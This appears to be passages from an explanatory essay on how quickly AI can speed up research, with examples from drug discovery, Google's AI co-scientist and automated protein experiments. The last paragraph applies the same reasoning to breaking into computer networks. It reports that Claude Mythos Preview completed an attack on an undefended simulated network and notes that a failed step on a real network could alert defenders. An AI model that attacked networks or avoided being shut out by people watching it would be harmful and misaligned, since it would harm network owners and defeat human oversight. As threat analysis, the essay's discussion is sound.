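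Better planning can still help companies choose better medicines to test in trials. Only about one in ten medicines that enter human trials reaches the market. At that rate, if companies test five independent candidates at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. Raising each candidate's chance to one in five increases this to 67 per cent.

A better medicine may also need a smaller trial. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of the effect's size, so a medicine that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Bostrom's point about tolerant designs also applies here, because doctors can make larger dosing errors if the harmful dose is a hundred times the useful dose than if it is only twice as high.

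Insilico Medicine's experience is an example. The company used AI both to choose a target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on that target. The company says it went from the target to a candidate medicine in about 18 months, which is unusually fast. Getting results from a trial in patients then took more than three years.

That trial, published in 2025, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With fewer than 20 patients in each group, the result is encouraging but far from conclusive, and larger trials will take years more. AI shortened the search for a molecule, but researchers still had to see what the molecule did in patients.

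Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research ideas, shows that thought and experiment can take very different amounts of time. In 2025, researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In about two days it proposed the explanation they had reached after years of work but hadn't yet published, though some of their earlier papers contained part of the answer. The researchers knew the explanation was right because they had already done the experiments.

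AI can also make experiments faster by controlling the equipment. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, an automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, so the improvement came from a great deal of trial and error. Experiments that mix chemicals on small plates are much easier to speed up than trials in which researchers must wait to see whether a patient's lungs recover.

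The goal also affects how many experiments a plan needs. A new medicine requires long trials because it must help people without harming them. An agent that didn't care about side effects could skip much of that work, although it would still have to find out whether the molecule had the intended effect. Critics who point to the years it takes to develop a medicine should therefore check whether the plan they are judging must meet the same standard.

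The answers to the five questions are very different for breaking into a computer network. The agent can learn a lot from published code and manuals, and it can test an attack on its own copy of the software within minutes. If a test fails, the agent can restore the copy and try again. Claude Mythos Preview carried out a complete attack on a simulated network that nobody was defending. On a real network, the fourth question matters most, because a single failed step may alert someone who can shut the agent out.
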